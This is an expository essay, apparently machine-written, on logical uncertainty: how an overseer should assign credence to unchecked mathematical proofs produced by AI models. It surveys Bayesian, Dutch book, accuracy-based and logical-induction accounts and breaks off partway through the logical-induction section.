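# How an overseer should assign credence to a model's claims about logical and mathematical facts

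## Credence in facts that logic already settles

An AI model can now give someone a mathematical result that they have no practical way to check. The overseer is the person, institution or weaker AI system that must decide how far to rely on that result. The overseer's uncertainty differs from uncertainty about tomorrow's rain, which depends on events that have not happened yet. A theorem already follows from definitions and axioms the overseer accepts, and the overseer is uncertain only because the work of deriving it remains to be done. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty, and the standard theory of probability does not easily accommodate it.

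OpenAI supplied an example in December 2026, when it released six papers by an unreleased model on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also matches that sphere smoothly. A counterexample would be an "exotic" sphere, and the lead paper argues over 177 pages, by the count of Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, that such spheres exist. Reading a paper like this is slow work. Grigori Perelman's proof of the original, three-dimensional conjecture ran to about seventy pages, and experts took some three years to satisfy themselves that it was right. There is also a queue. OpenAI had posted 722 other manuscripts in October, which mathematicians will need years to make sense of, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). An overseer who wants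 to build on the 177 pages next month will have to do it without the experts' verdict. (A machine-checked proof came with the papers; leave it aside for the moment.)

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the idea a practical meaning in the 1930s by defining it as a betting quotient, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts. If a ticket pays $1 when a statement is true, someone with credence 0.8 in the statement regards 80 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that a person's prices are coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss, exactly when they obey the axioms of probability:

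- No credence is below 0.
- Every logical truth has credence 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The credence in A on the supposition that B is true, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B). Bayes' rule follows from this definition and tells a reasoner how to revise a credence in a hypothesis H on learning evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example in a comment on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a frustum, which is a cone with its tip cut off, in terms of the height h and the radii r and R of the two ends. The formula gives the right answer for a cylinder, where r = R, and the person is 50% sure it is correct. A friend then points out that it also gives the right area for a flat ring, where h = 0. If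 the formula is correct (H), it is certain to pass this test (E), so P(E | H) = 1. Corfield assigns a credence of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and passing anyway. So P(E) = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the new credence in the formula is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

The remaining doubt is reasonable because the formula π(R + r)(R − r + h) passes both tests and is wrong. Its last factor should be √((R − r)² + h²).

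### What reasoning can settle, and at what price

A truth is a priori if one can know it by reasoning, without observing anything, as one can know that 7 is prime but not how tall Everest is. An overseer's grounds for believing an a priori truth can still be ordinary observations. For example, the overseer might observe that a model produced a proof, that its last fifty proofs held up, and that a checking program reported no errors. The overseer can apply Bayes' rule to these observations as to any others.

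Some mathematical statements can be settled by a finite computation. For example, there are programs that can find any chosen digit of pi or determine whether any given number is prime, and they are guaranteed to stop with the right answer.

Other statements have a proof that nobody has found. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach it, but nobody can say in advance when, because no computable function of a statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Usually we learn that such a proof exists only when someone finds it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, was one of these statements until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the model Claude proved it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof is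 60,000 pages long.

Some statements are independent of the axioms, meaning the axioms can neither prove nor disprove them. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, which is independent of the standard axioms of set theory if those axioms are consistent. The program that lists proofs would run forever without settling it. Doubt about an independent statement is not logical uncertainty in the strict sense, because the axioms the overseer accepts don't determine whether the statement is true.

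A fact that is decidable in principle can still be impractical to check, because decidability requires only that a procedure exists, however long it takes. Testing whether a 300-digit number is prime by trying every possible divisor up to its square root could take 10^150 divisions, which nobody will ever perform. A modern primality test takes seconds on a laptop. The statement's logical status is the same whichever method is used. When Yuan discussed the 10^100th digit of pi, no such shortcut was available, and nobody had the computing power to find the digit in a reasonable time.

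The effort needed to check a claim also depends on what the claimant provides. Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. Leonhard Euler found that it equals 641 × 6,700,417, and anyone can confirm this with one multiplication, however long Euler took to find it. Long proofs by AI models are often harder to check than to produce. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* that each result in OpenAI's October release cost between $100 and $1,000 of computing. For many of these results, a careful reading would probably cost far more.

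### Four propositions

When someone reports that a model's proof "checks out", they could have any of four propositions in mind:

1. The statement is true.
2. The statement is provable from the accepted axioms.
3. The argument on offer is valid.
4. The sentence that somebody checked is the one the overseer meant.

OpenAI released the December papers together with a proof written in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, and the program accepted the proof. But the Lean proof does not follow the lead paper. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the lead paper distinguishes its spheres from the standard one using Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, while the Lean proof deals with one construction by counting "nonabelian monopoles", which come from a different branch of geometry.

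So an overseer can now be all but certain that an exotic sphere exists, and that its existence is provable, while still being unsure whether the 177 pages are correct. Kim Morrison, who helped to develop the "lasagna modules" the lead paper relies on, takes roughly this position. The paper's approach has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!", Morrison (2026) writes good-humouredly in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*.

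Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the Lean proof an overseer had credence 0.6 that the lead paper's argument was valid, and thought that if it was not, an exotic sphere was as likely to exist as not. The credence that one exists was then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Now the overseer learns from another source that one does exist. A valid argument would have had a true conclusion, so this is evidence for the paper, but Bayes' rule raises the credence in its validity only to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If a topologist had instead found a fatal gap in the paper, the credence in its validity would have dropped to 0, but the credence that an exotic sphere exists would have dropped only to 0.5.

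Some proofs do have fatal gaps. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after its October release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. This removed the support for their theorems, but the theorems may still be true.

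Truth and provability can also diverge much more sharply. Kurt Gödel proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, are not enough to prove their own consistency. A mathematician who is nearly certain that the axioms are consistent should therefore be nearly certain that their consistency cannot be proved from them.

The fourth proposition, that the formal sentence matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, is the easiest to overlook. A checking program establishes that a proof supports a particular formal sentence, but somebody still has to compare that sentence with the conjecture. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) lists this comparison as a separate question from running the checker. An overseer also learns nothing from the Lean proof about whether there are *infinitely many* exotic spheres, because OpenAI left that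 claim out of the formal theorem.

Different results in the October release were open to different doubts. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but four days later, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the rest, the argument itself was in question, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A human expert who reads a proof can check both the argument and the statement it proves. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists did this for the release's most celebrated result, a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. There are too few number theorists to check every result this way.

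### The digit of pi

On the standard theory, a credence such as 0.6 in a mathematical claim does not make sense, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. The example of a remote digit of pi shows why in three steps.

If credences are coherent, every logical truth has credence 1, and so does every consequence of what one is already certain of. Let A stand for the axioms of arithmetic, held with credence 1, and let T be any theorem. A cannot be true while T is false, so P(A and not T) = 0. Then P(A) = P(A and T) + P(A and not T) = P(A and T), so P(A and T) = 1. P(T) cannot be lower than P(A and T), so it is also 1. This holds whether or not anybody has proved T, or ever could in practice.

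The value of the 10^100th digit of pi follows logically from the definition of pi and ordinary arithmetic. If the digit is 7, a coherent reasoner has credence 1 that it is 7 and credence 0 that it is any other digit.

Yet 1/10 seems to be the right credence for each possible value of an unknown digit of pi. Yuan gave this answer in 2016, when it was still an open problem whether the ten digits occur equally often in pi in the long run, and it is hard to see what else someone who doesn't know the digit could sensibly say. Someone who gave 0.9 for a 7 without a calculation to support it would seem to be making a mistake, even if the digit turned out to be 7.

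Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, observed that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. In the same passage, which the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes, Savage asks whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking" or whether that would "entail paradox."

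Assigning credence to facts that logic already settles may lead to paradox. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski consider a bet on whether the 10^100th digit is odd or even, with credence 0.5 in each. One of the two answers contradicts arithmetic, and a contradiction implies anything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. The bettor therefore seems to have a 0.5 chance of winning a billion dollars, and should pay up to half a billion to take the bet. This conclusion is absurd, but it comes from the usual method of asking what would happen if a statement were true and weighting the answer by the statement's credence. That method works for coins because a coin could have landed the other way.

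The probability axioms allow a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to doubt an independent statement, which is one that the axioms of arithmetic don't settle. But an overseer's doubts about a digit, a primality claim or an unread theorem mostly concern things that those axioms do settle. Even Corfield's modest calculation violates the probability axioms, since it gives credence 0.6 to a piece of algebra that a coherent reasoner would already have worked out. Some philosophers reply that certainty of every logical truth is an ideal that no real reasoner attains, and others would weaken the probability axioms.

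### What an overseer needs

Whichever reply is right, the overseer still has to decide whether to build on the 177 pages. To decide, it needs a number it can act on, just as the person in Savage's example who has to bet can act on 1/10.

The overseer also needs a way to check whether its credences are well calibrated. This takes many claims, because a single claim turns out either true or false, and neither result can show whether 1/10 was the right credence. For example, a person who gives each of a thousand remote digits of pi a 1/10 chance of being 7 should find about a hundred 7s.

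Finally, an overseer needs a rule for when to pay for a check. Suppose that relying on a claim gains g if the claim is true and loses l if it is false, that ignoring the claim gains nothing, and that the overseer's credence is p. Relying on the claim unchecked is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average. A perfect check would let the overseer rely on the claim only when it is true, which is worth pg minus the price of the check. So an overseer who would otherwise have relied on the claim should pay up to (1 − p)l, and one who would otherwise have ignored it should pay up to pg. With a credence of 0.95, a possible gain of $100,000 and a possible loss of $1 million, the check is worth up to $50,000. With a credence of 0.999, it is worth up to $1,000.

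## Must a rational reasoner be certain of every logical truth?

A coherent overseer is certain of the truth or falsity of every claim its axioms settle, so it would have no reason to pay anyone to check a proof. Mathematics journals do have proofs checked. Yet two of the best-known arguments in the theory of rational belief lead to the conclusion that a rational reasoner must have this certainty, and philosophers who dislike that conclusion have had to find the faulty premise.

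It helps to have two people in mind. One gives credence 1/10 to each possible value of the 10^100th digit of pi. The other is a student who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but has never seen Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and who gives that theorem a credence of 0.7. (The proof is short. Multiply together any finite list of primes and add 1. Every prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1 when it divides the result, so the result's prime factors are missing from the list.)

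### Two arguments for certainty

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out the Dutch book argument of Ramsey and de Finetti in roughly these steps:

1. A person with credence p in a statement should pay any price below p dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.
2. If the person's credences break the probability axioms, some set of bets at such prices loses money in every logically possible world. If they obey the axioms, no set does.
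3. Credences that commit a person to a loss in every possible world are irrational.

De Finetti proved step 2. By step 1, the student should pay 29 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the axioms hold and there are only finitely many primes. That ticket pays in no logically possible world, so the student is certain to lose the 29 cents. If the remote digit of pi is 7, the person with credence 1/10 in a 3 will likewise pay 9 cents for a worthless ticket.

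The accuracy argument, which James Joyce published in 1998, replaces money with closeness to the truth. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared gap between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. The argument requires a measure by which people always expect their own credence to be less inaccurate than any other. For example, someone with credence 0.7 expects an inaccuracy of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 from stating 0.7, and 0.22 from stating 0.8. For any such measure, a theorem like de Finetti's shows that a set of credences breaks the axioms exactly when some alternative set is less inaccurate in every possible world. The argument's last premise is that it is irrational to hold credences when some alternative is certain to be closer to the truth.

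The student's credence of 0.7 has an inaccuracy of 0.3² = 0.09. Assigning a credence of 1/10 to each of the ten digits has a total inaccuracy of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. In both cases, certainty of the right answer would have had an inaccuracy of zero.

Neither argument is as strong here as it is against ordinary incoherence. Someone who gives credence 0.2 to each of the ten digits will pay almost $2 for ten tickets, exactly one of which pays $1, so a bookmaker can profit without computing the digit. To exploit someone who gives each digit 1/10, the bookmaker must first compute it, and losing to an opponent who has seen the answer is not obviously irrational. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, objects to the accuracy argument on the grounds that an attitude can be accurate without being rational. Someone who was certain of Fermat's last theorem in 1980, when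 no proof was in sight, had a perfectly accurate but irrational attitude.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Most Bayesians reply that logical omniscience is an ideal, which can mean two things. It might be a convenient falsehood, like the continuous quantities ecologists often use to model the size of an animal population. Animals come in whole numbers, but the mathematics is easier and the error does no harm. Or it might be a true description of perfect rationality. Smithies (2015) defends this bolder claim in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, arguing that a perfectly rational reasoner would be certain of every logical truth and that anyone who is not is less than perfectly rational, even if ordinary human standards excuse this.

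Smithies then has to explain why perfection requires omniscience about logic but not about everything else. For example, why should it be worse not to know the least prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds? The philosopher Daniel Garber called this asymmetry "on the face of it, absurd", in a passage that Titelbaum quotes in *Rationality's Fixed Point*.

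Smithies answers with a thought experiment about a demon. If the demon feeds someone false sights and sounds, the victim will have many false beliefs but may still be reasoning flawlessly. If the demon instead makes contradictions seem true, and the victim believes them for that reason, it is natural to say that the demon has made the victim less rational.

David Christensen, another defender of the ideal, gives an example that Dogramaci reports. Cherry and Kelly are both confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly is also confident that she is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Cherry only lacks information, but Kelly has made a serious mistake in reasoning. Christensen thinks a reasoner who never made Kelly's kind of mistake would be logically omniscient, because a chain of simple steps like the one she missed can reach every consequence of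 what one believes.

Titelbaum reaches the same conclusion from a principle that hardly anyone would reject: one should be at least as confident of a statement as of anything that entails it. It would be odd, for example, to think the Yankees more likely to win the World Series than to play in it. Every statement entails every logical truth, so one should be at least as confident of a logical truth as of any other statement. Titelbaum allows exceptions for truths too obscure for a given reasoner, but warns that they can let the reasoner be less confident of a conclusion than of the premises that entail it. Someone allowed a credence of 0.9 in "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is" may be up to 0.1 more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates, a human, is mortal.

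One objection is that an ideal nobody can approach gives no guidance. Christensen replies with an analogy to chess. Garry Kasparov was a superb player but not an ideal one, and we still understand what an ideal player would be. Titelbaum likewise separates evaluation from advice, because pointing out a flaw in someone's state of mind is different from telling them to remove it.

The ideal of being certain of every logical truth can still be used to grade credences once the answer is known, but it is much less useful before then. To get closer to the ideal about an unknown digit of pi, a person would have to raise their credence in the true value and lower the rest without knowing which value is true. Raising the credence that the digit is 7 from 0.1 to 0.5 greatly improves accuracy if the digit is 7 and reduces it otherwise.

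Dogramaci doubts that there is an ideal here. An ideally fast singer would sing very fast, but nobody ought to sing like that, and "calculate faster" is likewise not a rule of rationality. Dogramaci also borrows the philosopher Gilbert Harman's maxim to avoid clutter, since most consequences of what we believe are not worth a thought. Kelly's mistake was to miss a simple consequence that she ought to have been interested in. Unlike a chess player, who has to move, a believer can decline to have an opinion. This last point is less help to an overseer, who may have to decide by next month whether to build on a 177-page proof.

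A different objection concerns higher-order evidence, which is evidence about one's own reasoning. Suppose the student finds a valid proof, then learns that most students who think they have proved the theorem have blundered. Smithies holds that this news can prevent the student from using the justification the proof provides but cannot take that justification away, so an ideal reasoner would remain certain. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper objects that such a reasoner would have to regard itself as lucky to be right, which would be irrational, and concludes that even ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience. An overseer should hope that Skipper is right, because most of its evidence is higher-order, such as how often a model's proofs fail and how often readers of those proofs miss the failure.

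If the ideal is correct, the right credence in an unchecked claim is 1 if the axioms prove it and 0 if they refute it. An overseer who doesn't know which is the case can't apply this rule. Under Smithies's ordinary standards, a credence in between is excusable, but those standards don't specify what it should be.

### Possibilities that nobody has ruled out

When Savage raised the problem of the remote digit in 1967, he left open whether to change the theory or use it differently. The statistician I. J. Good favored changing the theory. His "evolving" probabilities can change through thought, without any new observation, and two statements must have the same probability only once the reasoner has seen that they are equivalent. On this view, the 1/10 and the 0.7 are both acceptable until somebody works out the answer, and an overseer's credence in a proof may rise as the overseer reads it.

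Ian Hacking, also in 1967, argued that the Dutch book argument itself gives a reason to allow uncertainty about logical truths. Under that argument, credences are irrational if they lead to a loss "in every possible world", so the result depends on which worlds count as possible. Pettigrew, who extends Hacking's idea to the accuracy argument, considers what would follow if only the actual world counted. Losing any bet would then be irrational, which confuses being rational with being right. People should not be held responsible for facts they had no way to discover, and the same is true of logical facts they have not had the time or means to work out. The worlds that count are therefore those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, calculation or other thinking, which Hacking called personally possible. A world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold but there are only finitely many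 primes is personally possible for a student until the student follows Euclid's proof.

Rerun over these worlds, the Dutch book and accuracy arguments establish a weaker requirement, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. A person's credences must be a weighted average of the ways things could turn out in the personally possible worlds:

c(X) = the sum, over those worlds w, of λ(w) × v(w, X)

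Here v(w, X) is 1 if X is true in world w and 0 if it is false, and the weights λ(w) are at least 0 and add up to 1. A reasoner no longer has to respect logical connections they haven't noticed. Someone who hasn't noticed that C is the statement "A or B" may assign any credences to A, B and C. Once they notice, their credence in C must be at least as high as their credence in each of A and B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they then work out that A and B cannot both be true, their credence in C must equal that sum.

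Someone who knows only that a digit is one of ten has ten kinds of world to consider, and may give each a weight of 1/10. Giving every digit a credence of 0.2 is still irrational, because the weights must add up to 1 and these add up to 2. The student may keep the credence of 0.7 until they have read and understood the proof, and must then move to 1. The billion-dollar bet on the parity of a digit also stops being a puzzle, because a world in which an even digit is odd need not be one in which the bettor is rich, and the bettor has presumably ruled that out.

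The same weights determine how credences should change when an overseer learns something by thinking. In an example adapted from Pettigrew, an overseer has credence 1/4 in theorem A from one manuscript, 2/3 in theorem B from another, and 3/4 that at least one of them is true. These credences imply weights of 2/12 on both being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. The overseer then works out that A and B contradict each other, so it rules out both being true and divides the other weights by 10/12 to make them add up to 1 again. Its credence in A drops from 0.25 to 0.1, and its credence in B only from 0.67 to 0.6. Pettigrew shows that anyone who plans to revise in a way that no such weights could produce is open to a Dutch book spread over time.

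Pettigrew argues that a person who rules nothing out, and so can believe almost anything, still has reason to think. The argument, which Hacking had anticipated, uses a theorem that Good published in 1967. Suppose someone has to make a decision and could first learn which of several possibilities holds. By their present credences, they can expect to do at least as well by learning before they decide, and better if what they learn might change the decision. Thinking takes time and effort, so they should think whenever the expected improvement outweighs them.

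The overseer's rule for deciding whether to check a claim is a special case. A perfect check of a claim one would otherwise rely on is worth the chance that the claim is false times the loss if it is. Suppose the student stands to gain or lose $100 by relying on Euclid's theorem. At a credence of 0.7, the answer is worth up to $30, and the proof takes ten minutes to read, so the student should read it rather than stay at 0.7. The person with the remote digit can reasonably stay uncertain, because no realistic prize would justify the computation.

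The same ignorance can therefore be reasonable in one person and unreasonable in another. Pettigrew, who has taught logic and derived de Morgan's laws a hundred times, would be irrational to doubt them; a first-year student might not be. A being that could think without effort would have to be certain of every logical truth, but it could still reasonably not know how many books a library holds, because counting them would take effort. So Pettigrew's view agrees with Smithies's ideal for beings to whom that ideal could apply.

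Dogramaci suspects that approaches of this kind forbid nothing. His target is Robbie Williams's version, in which the only worlds that count are those that "might" be actual as far as the person is concerned. A student who understands every line of a proof but still has doubts can always say that the conclusion might be false. Pettigrew replies that ruling out a possibility and setting a credence are separate processes, and that one can malfunction while the other works. Somebody who has derived a formula many times but whose credence in it slips to 0.5 has made a mistake. I think the reply is correct, though it would be easier to apply to an institution, which can keep a log of what has been ruled out, than to a student, whose mind is the only record.

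Applied to an overseer, Personal Probabilism permits any credence in an unchecked claim, as long as the credence fits the logical connections the overseer has noticed. For example, credence that there are infinitely many exotic spheres must not exceed credence that there is at least one. But once a possibility has zero credence, updating by Bayes' rule can never raise it. An overseer who had read one of OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts, found no error and given zero credence to a mistake could not have updated on the news of the sign error. Such a reader learns only that they found no error, which should leave some credence that there is one.

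### Restricting the logic

Garber's 1983 proposal responded to a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed that the equations of general relativity (H) entail the extra shift (E), his result supported H, although nobody had learned anything new about Mercury. If E was already known with certainty, conditioning on it changes nothing. Physicists had learned that H entails E.

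Garber therefore adds "H entails E" to the language as an atomic sentence. The logic ignores the internal structure of atomic sentences, so a reasoner can be unsure whether this one is true. The only rule that gives "entails" its meaning is that if H and "H entails E" are both true, so is E. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist has credence 0.4 in H, and that their credence in "H entails E" is 0.5 given that H is true and 0.2 given that H is false. Their overall credence in "H entails E" is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. If they learn that H does entail E, their credence in H rises to 0.2 / 0.32, or about 0.63.

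This allows a credence of 1/10 in the digit of pi and 0.7 in the student's theorem, because both depend on entailments that count as atomic. Since the student is certain of the axioms, she must also be at least as confident in the theorem as she is that the axioms entail it. Likewise, an overseer should be at least as confident that a claim is true as that it is provable.

However, as Titelbaum points out, Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every truth of sentential logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Pettigrew describes a student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a logical truth. It is surely not irrational for the student to be less than certain before filling in the table's four rows. A sentence with n letters needs 2^n rows, so no computer working row by row could finish the table for a sentence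 with three hundred letters. One can even write "this 300-digit number is prime" as a sentential formula, with letters for the binary digits of its possible factors, so Garber's reasoner would already have to know whether the number is prime.

Haim Gaifman (2004) drew the boundary elsewhere, giving a reasoner probabilities over a limited stock of sentences and requiring coherence only with deductions that stay inside the stock. Any known method of calculating the remote digit of pi involves too many intermediate results for anyone's stock, so a credence of 1/10 is allowed. The student's doubt is also allowed, as long as some line of Euclid's proof is missing from the stock. If every line is there, the student must be certain of the last one, even without having noticed that the lines form a proof. An overseer with a valid proof in its files would likewise have to be certain of the conclusion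 once it had formed a view on each line separately, which is roughly what happens when several readers each review part of a long manuscript.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) make this complaint in general form in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, arguing that the actual doubts of a person with limited time need not match Garber's boundary or Gaifman's. They add that Garber, Gaifman and Hacking did not explain how such a person should make decisions. Pettigrew has since used Good's theorem to supply part of the explanation for Hacking's version.

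### Reasoning in steps

Accounts of which possibilities are open to a reasoner don't explain how the reasoner rules them out. Dogramaci combines Hacking's idea with Harman's to propose rules about reasoning itself. If you are considering a statement and evidence that puts you in a position to know it, you should become certain of it on the basis of that evidence. If you can know that exactly one of several statements is true, you should revise your credences in them to add up to 1. A simple deductive step puts you in a position to know its conclusion, but you need a proof to be in that position for a theorem many steps away.

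So nobody has to be certain about the remote digit, but anyone who considers the ten candidates should have credences in them that add up to 1. The student may doubt Euclid's theorem before seeing the proof, but not afterwards. Dogramaci drops the requirement to look for consequences that are of no interest.

Dogramaci's rule about certainty is hard for an overseer to apply because it depends on what a person is in a position to know. Dogramaci accepts that people can be certain they have hands, simply because they are in a position to know it, and the same would go for a theorem whose proof they have understood. A second check of the proof would then be worthless. But Dogramaci also mentions that the first proof of Fermat's last theorem that Andrew Wiles presented in public contained an error. Those who followed it and found it convincing were not in a position to know the theorem, but they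 could hardly have told the difference. An overseer can use Dogramaci's rule about credences adding up to 1, but should be slow to use the rule about certainty.

Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring think that Hacking's account misses what ordinary people can infer with the resources they have. As Pettigrew describes it, their approach limits the length of the deductions a reasoner can carry out. The remote digit is beyond everyone's limit, but Euclid's proof is within a good student's, so a good student has less excuse for the 0.7 than a poor one. For an overseer, how much doubt is excusable therefore depends partly on the length of the proof, and a faster reader or a better tool reduces the excuse. Pettigrew regards the two projects as complementary because Skipper and Bjerring model how a person arrives at a logical truth, and Pettigrew's rules apply after that.

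Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo drop the assumption that a person has a single set of credences. In their "fragmented" decision theory, a person has a separate set for each kind of choice they might face, and each set must respect whatever logic is obvious in that situation. Someone asked for a factor of 4,294,967,297 may have no idea, but can work out in a minute whether 641 is one. The student's credence in Euclid's theorem could be 0.7 as a quiz answer and 1 with the proof on the desk. The credence for the digit of pi stays at 1/10, because nobody has the digit to hand in any situation. Large institutions are literally fragmented, since the department that found a hole in a lemma is often not the one deciding whether to rely on the theorem. Elga and Rayo's theory can make sense of an overseer like this, and suggests that its credence in a claim depends on which part of it is asked.

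It is unclear whether anyone can do better. In a 2026 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that standard Bayesian theory treats all of a person's information as instantly accessible. He doubts that there has to be a simple, systematic theory of what happens when some of it is not.

### How incoherent is 1/10?

Seidenfeld and colleagues instead concede that doubt about a mathematical fact is incoherent, and ask how incoherent it is. Rounding a set of probabilities can make them incoherent, but rounding to ten decimal places is hardly as bad as rounding to two.

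Their measure, the rate of guaranteed loss, divides the amount an opponent is sure to win from a set of bets the person accepts by the escrow, the money set aside to cover the person's losses. For a single bet, the escrow is the most the person could lose on it. The opponent chooses the bets that make the rate as high as possible. For example, someone who gives 0.2 to each of ten digits pays $2 for ten tickets and gets $1 back. The escrow is $2 and the sure loss is $1, so the rate is 1/2. If the person gives 0.1 to each digit instead, the tickets cost $1 and return $1, so the rate is 0.

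That calculation assumes the opponent doesn't know the digit. Now suppose the digit is 7 and the opponent has computed it. The opponent buys a ticket on 7 for 10 cents and collects $1, so the person loses 90 cents. Since only one outcome was possible, 90 cents is also the most the person could have lost, and the rate of guaranteed loss is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. A credence of 0.99 gives the same rate, because the person loses one cent out of a possible one cent. For facts of logic and mathematics, the three statisticians therefore divide by the size of the stake instead, here $1. This "neutral" rate is the distance between the credence and the truth. It is 0.9 for a credence of 0.1 in the true digit, 0.1 for a credence of 0.1 in a false one, and 0.3 for the student.

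The neutral rate is useful for studying what happens when someone learns from a computation. If darts are thrown at random at a circle with a square inscribed in it, the share that lands in the square tends to 2/π, so the darts carry information about the digits of pi. A coherent person who knows some geometry cannot learn from them, because that person is already certain of every digit. Good suggested a way round this, in which an assistant, whom he called the Statistician's Stooge, hides what the region is from the statistician, who then estimates its share by Bayes' rule. In the example Seidenfeld and colleagues give, 10^16 darts produce a share of 0.63661977236, and the stooge can report that the statistician's probability for a 2 in the sixth decimal place of pi is above 0.999.

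An overseer does something similar when it ignores what a manuscript is about and treats it as one draw from a large pile in which an unknown share of manuscripts are sound. The difficulty in both cases is deciding exactly what to ignore.

Seidenfeld and colleagues do without the stooge. They prove that if someone with incoherent credences keeps using Bayes' rule in the dart experiment, the neutral rate will almost surely fall to 0 as the darts accumulate. They also show that a person whose credences in several exclusive possibilities don't add up to 1 can use the usual formula for conditional bets without becoming more incoherent. An overseer may therefore treat the results of partial checks as evidence about an unproved formula or an unread theorem, and revise by Bayes' rule, without first becoming logically omniscient. But the convergence proof requires a supply of independent observations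 whose chances depend on the answer. Darts provide these for the early digits of pi, but nobody has them for the 10^100th digit, and the pages of a single manuscript are not independent of each other. An overseer also can't calculate its own neutral rate for an unchecked claim, because that rate is 1 − p if the claim is true and p if it is false.

Hacking, Garber and Gaifman still give no reason to prefer a credence of 1/10 in each digit. Suppose that someone gives 0.91 to a 7 and 0.01 to each of the other digits, for no reason. The ten credences add up to 1, so an opponent who doesn't know the digit has no sure win, and all three accounts would have to permit them. The person can expect to lose money only over many digits, by repeatedly paying 90 cents for $1 tickets on 7 when only about one in ten pays out. Logical induction, a theory from 2016, is based on losses of this kind. It requires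 only that no betting strategy a computer could carry out can win without limit while risking a limited amount.

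## Logical induction: credences as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) bases its account of reasonable credence on losses that accumulate over many bets, such as those of someone who gives 0.91 to a 7 at every remote position in pi. The ordinary Dutch book argument rules out credences that lead to any sure loss, but under this standard a reasoner fails only if a reasonably fast computer program could keep winning against it without limit while risking a limited sum. The paper also describes an algorithm whose credences meet the standard.

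Earlier work had also aimed at the long run. Gaifman worked out in 1964 what makes credences in logical sentences coherent, and in 2012 Abram Demski published a computable method whose credences become coherent in the limit of unlimited time. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own. A program could give every sentence credence 0, search through all possible proofs, and switch a sentence to 1 when it found a proof. Every theorem would eventually get credence 1, but its credence would be useless until then. Much stronger requirements can be impossible to meet. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined credences with many attractive properties, including growing certainty in a true generalization as its instances are confirmed. Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no computer can even approximate these credences. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up growing certainty in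 true generalizations and asked instead for credences that become reasonable well before the proofs are found.

### Shares, proofs and traders

Logical induction uses a formal language that can express any claim about whole numbers or about what a computer program will output. Each sentence in the language has a share that pays out like the $1 tickets of Ramsey and de Finetti. Every day the reasoner publishes its credences as a list of prices, and must buy or sell at those prices.

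A deductive process reveals which sentences are true. It is a program that adds a finite number of sentences each day to a list of established ones. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The process can also be pictured as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

A trader is a program that produces buy and sell orders each day. Its running time on day n must stay below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ steps. A trader can therefore take longer on later days, but a program whose running time doubles each day doesn't qualify.

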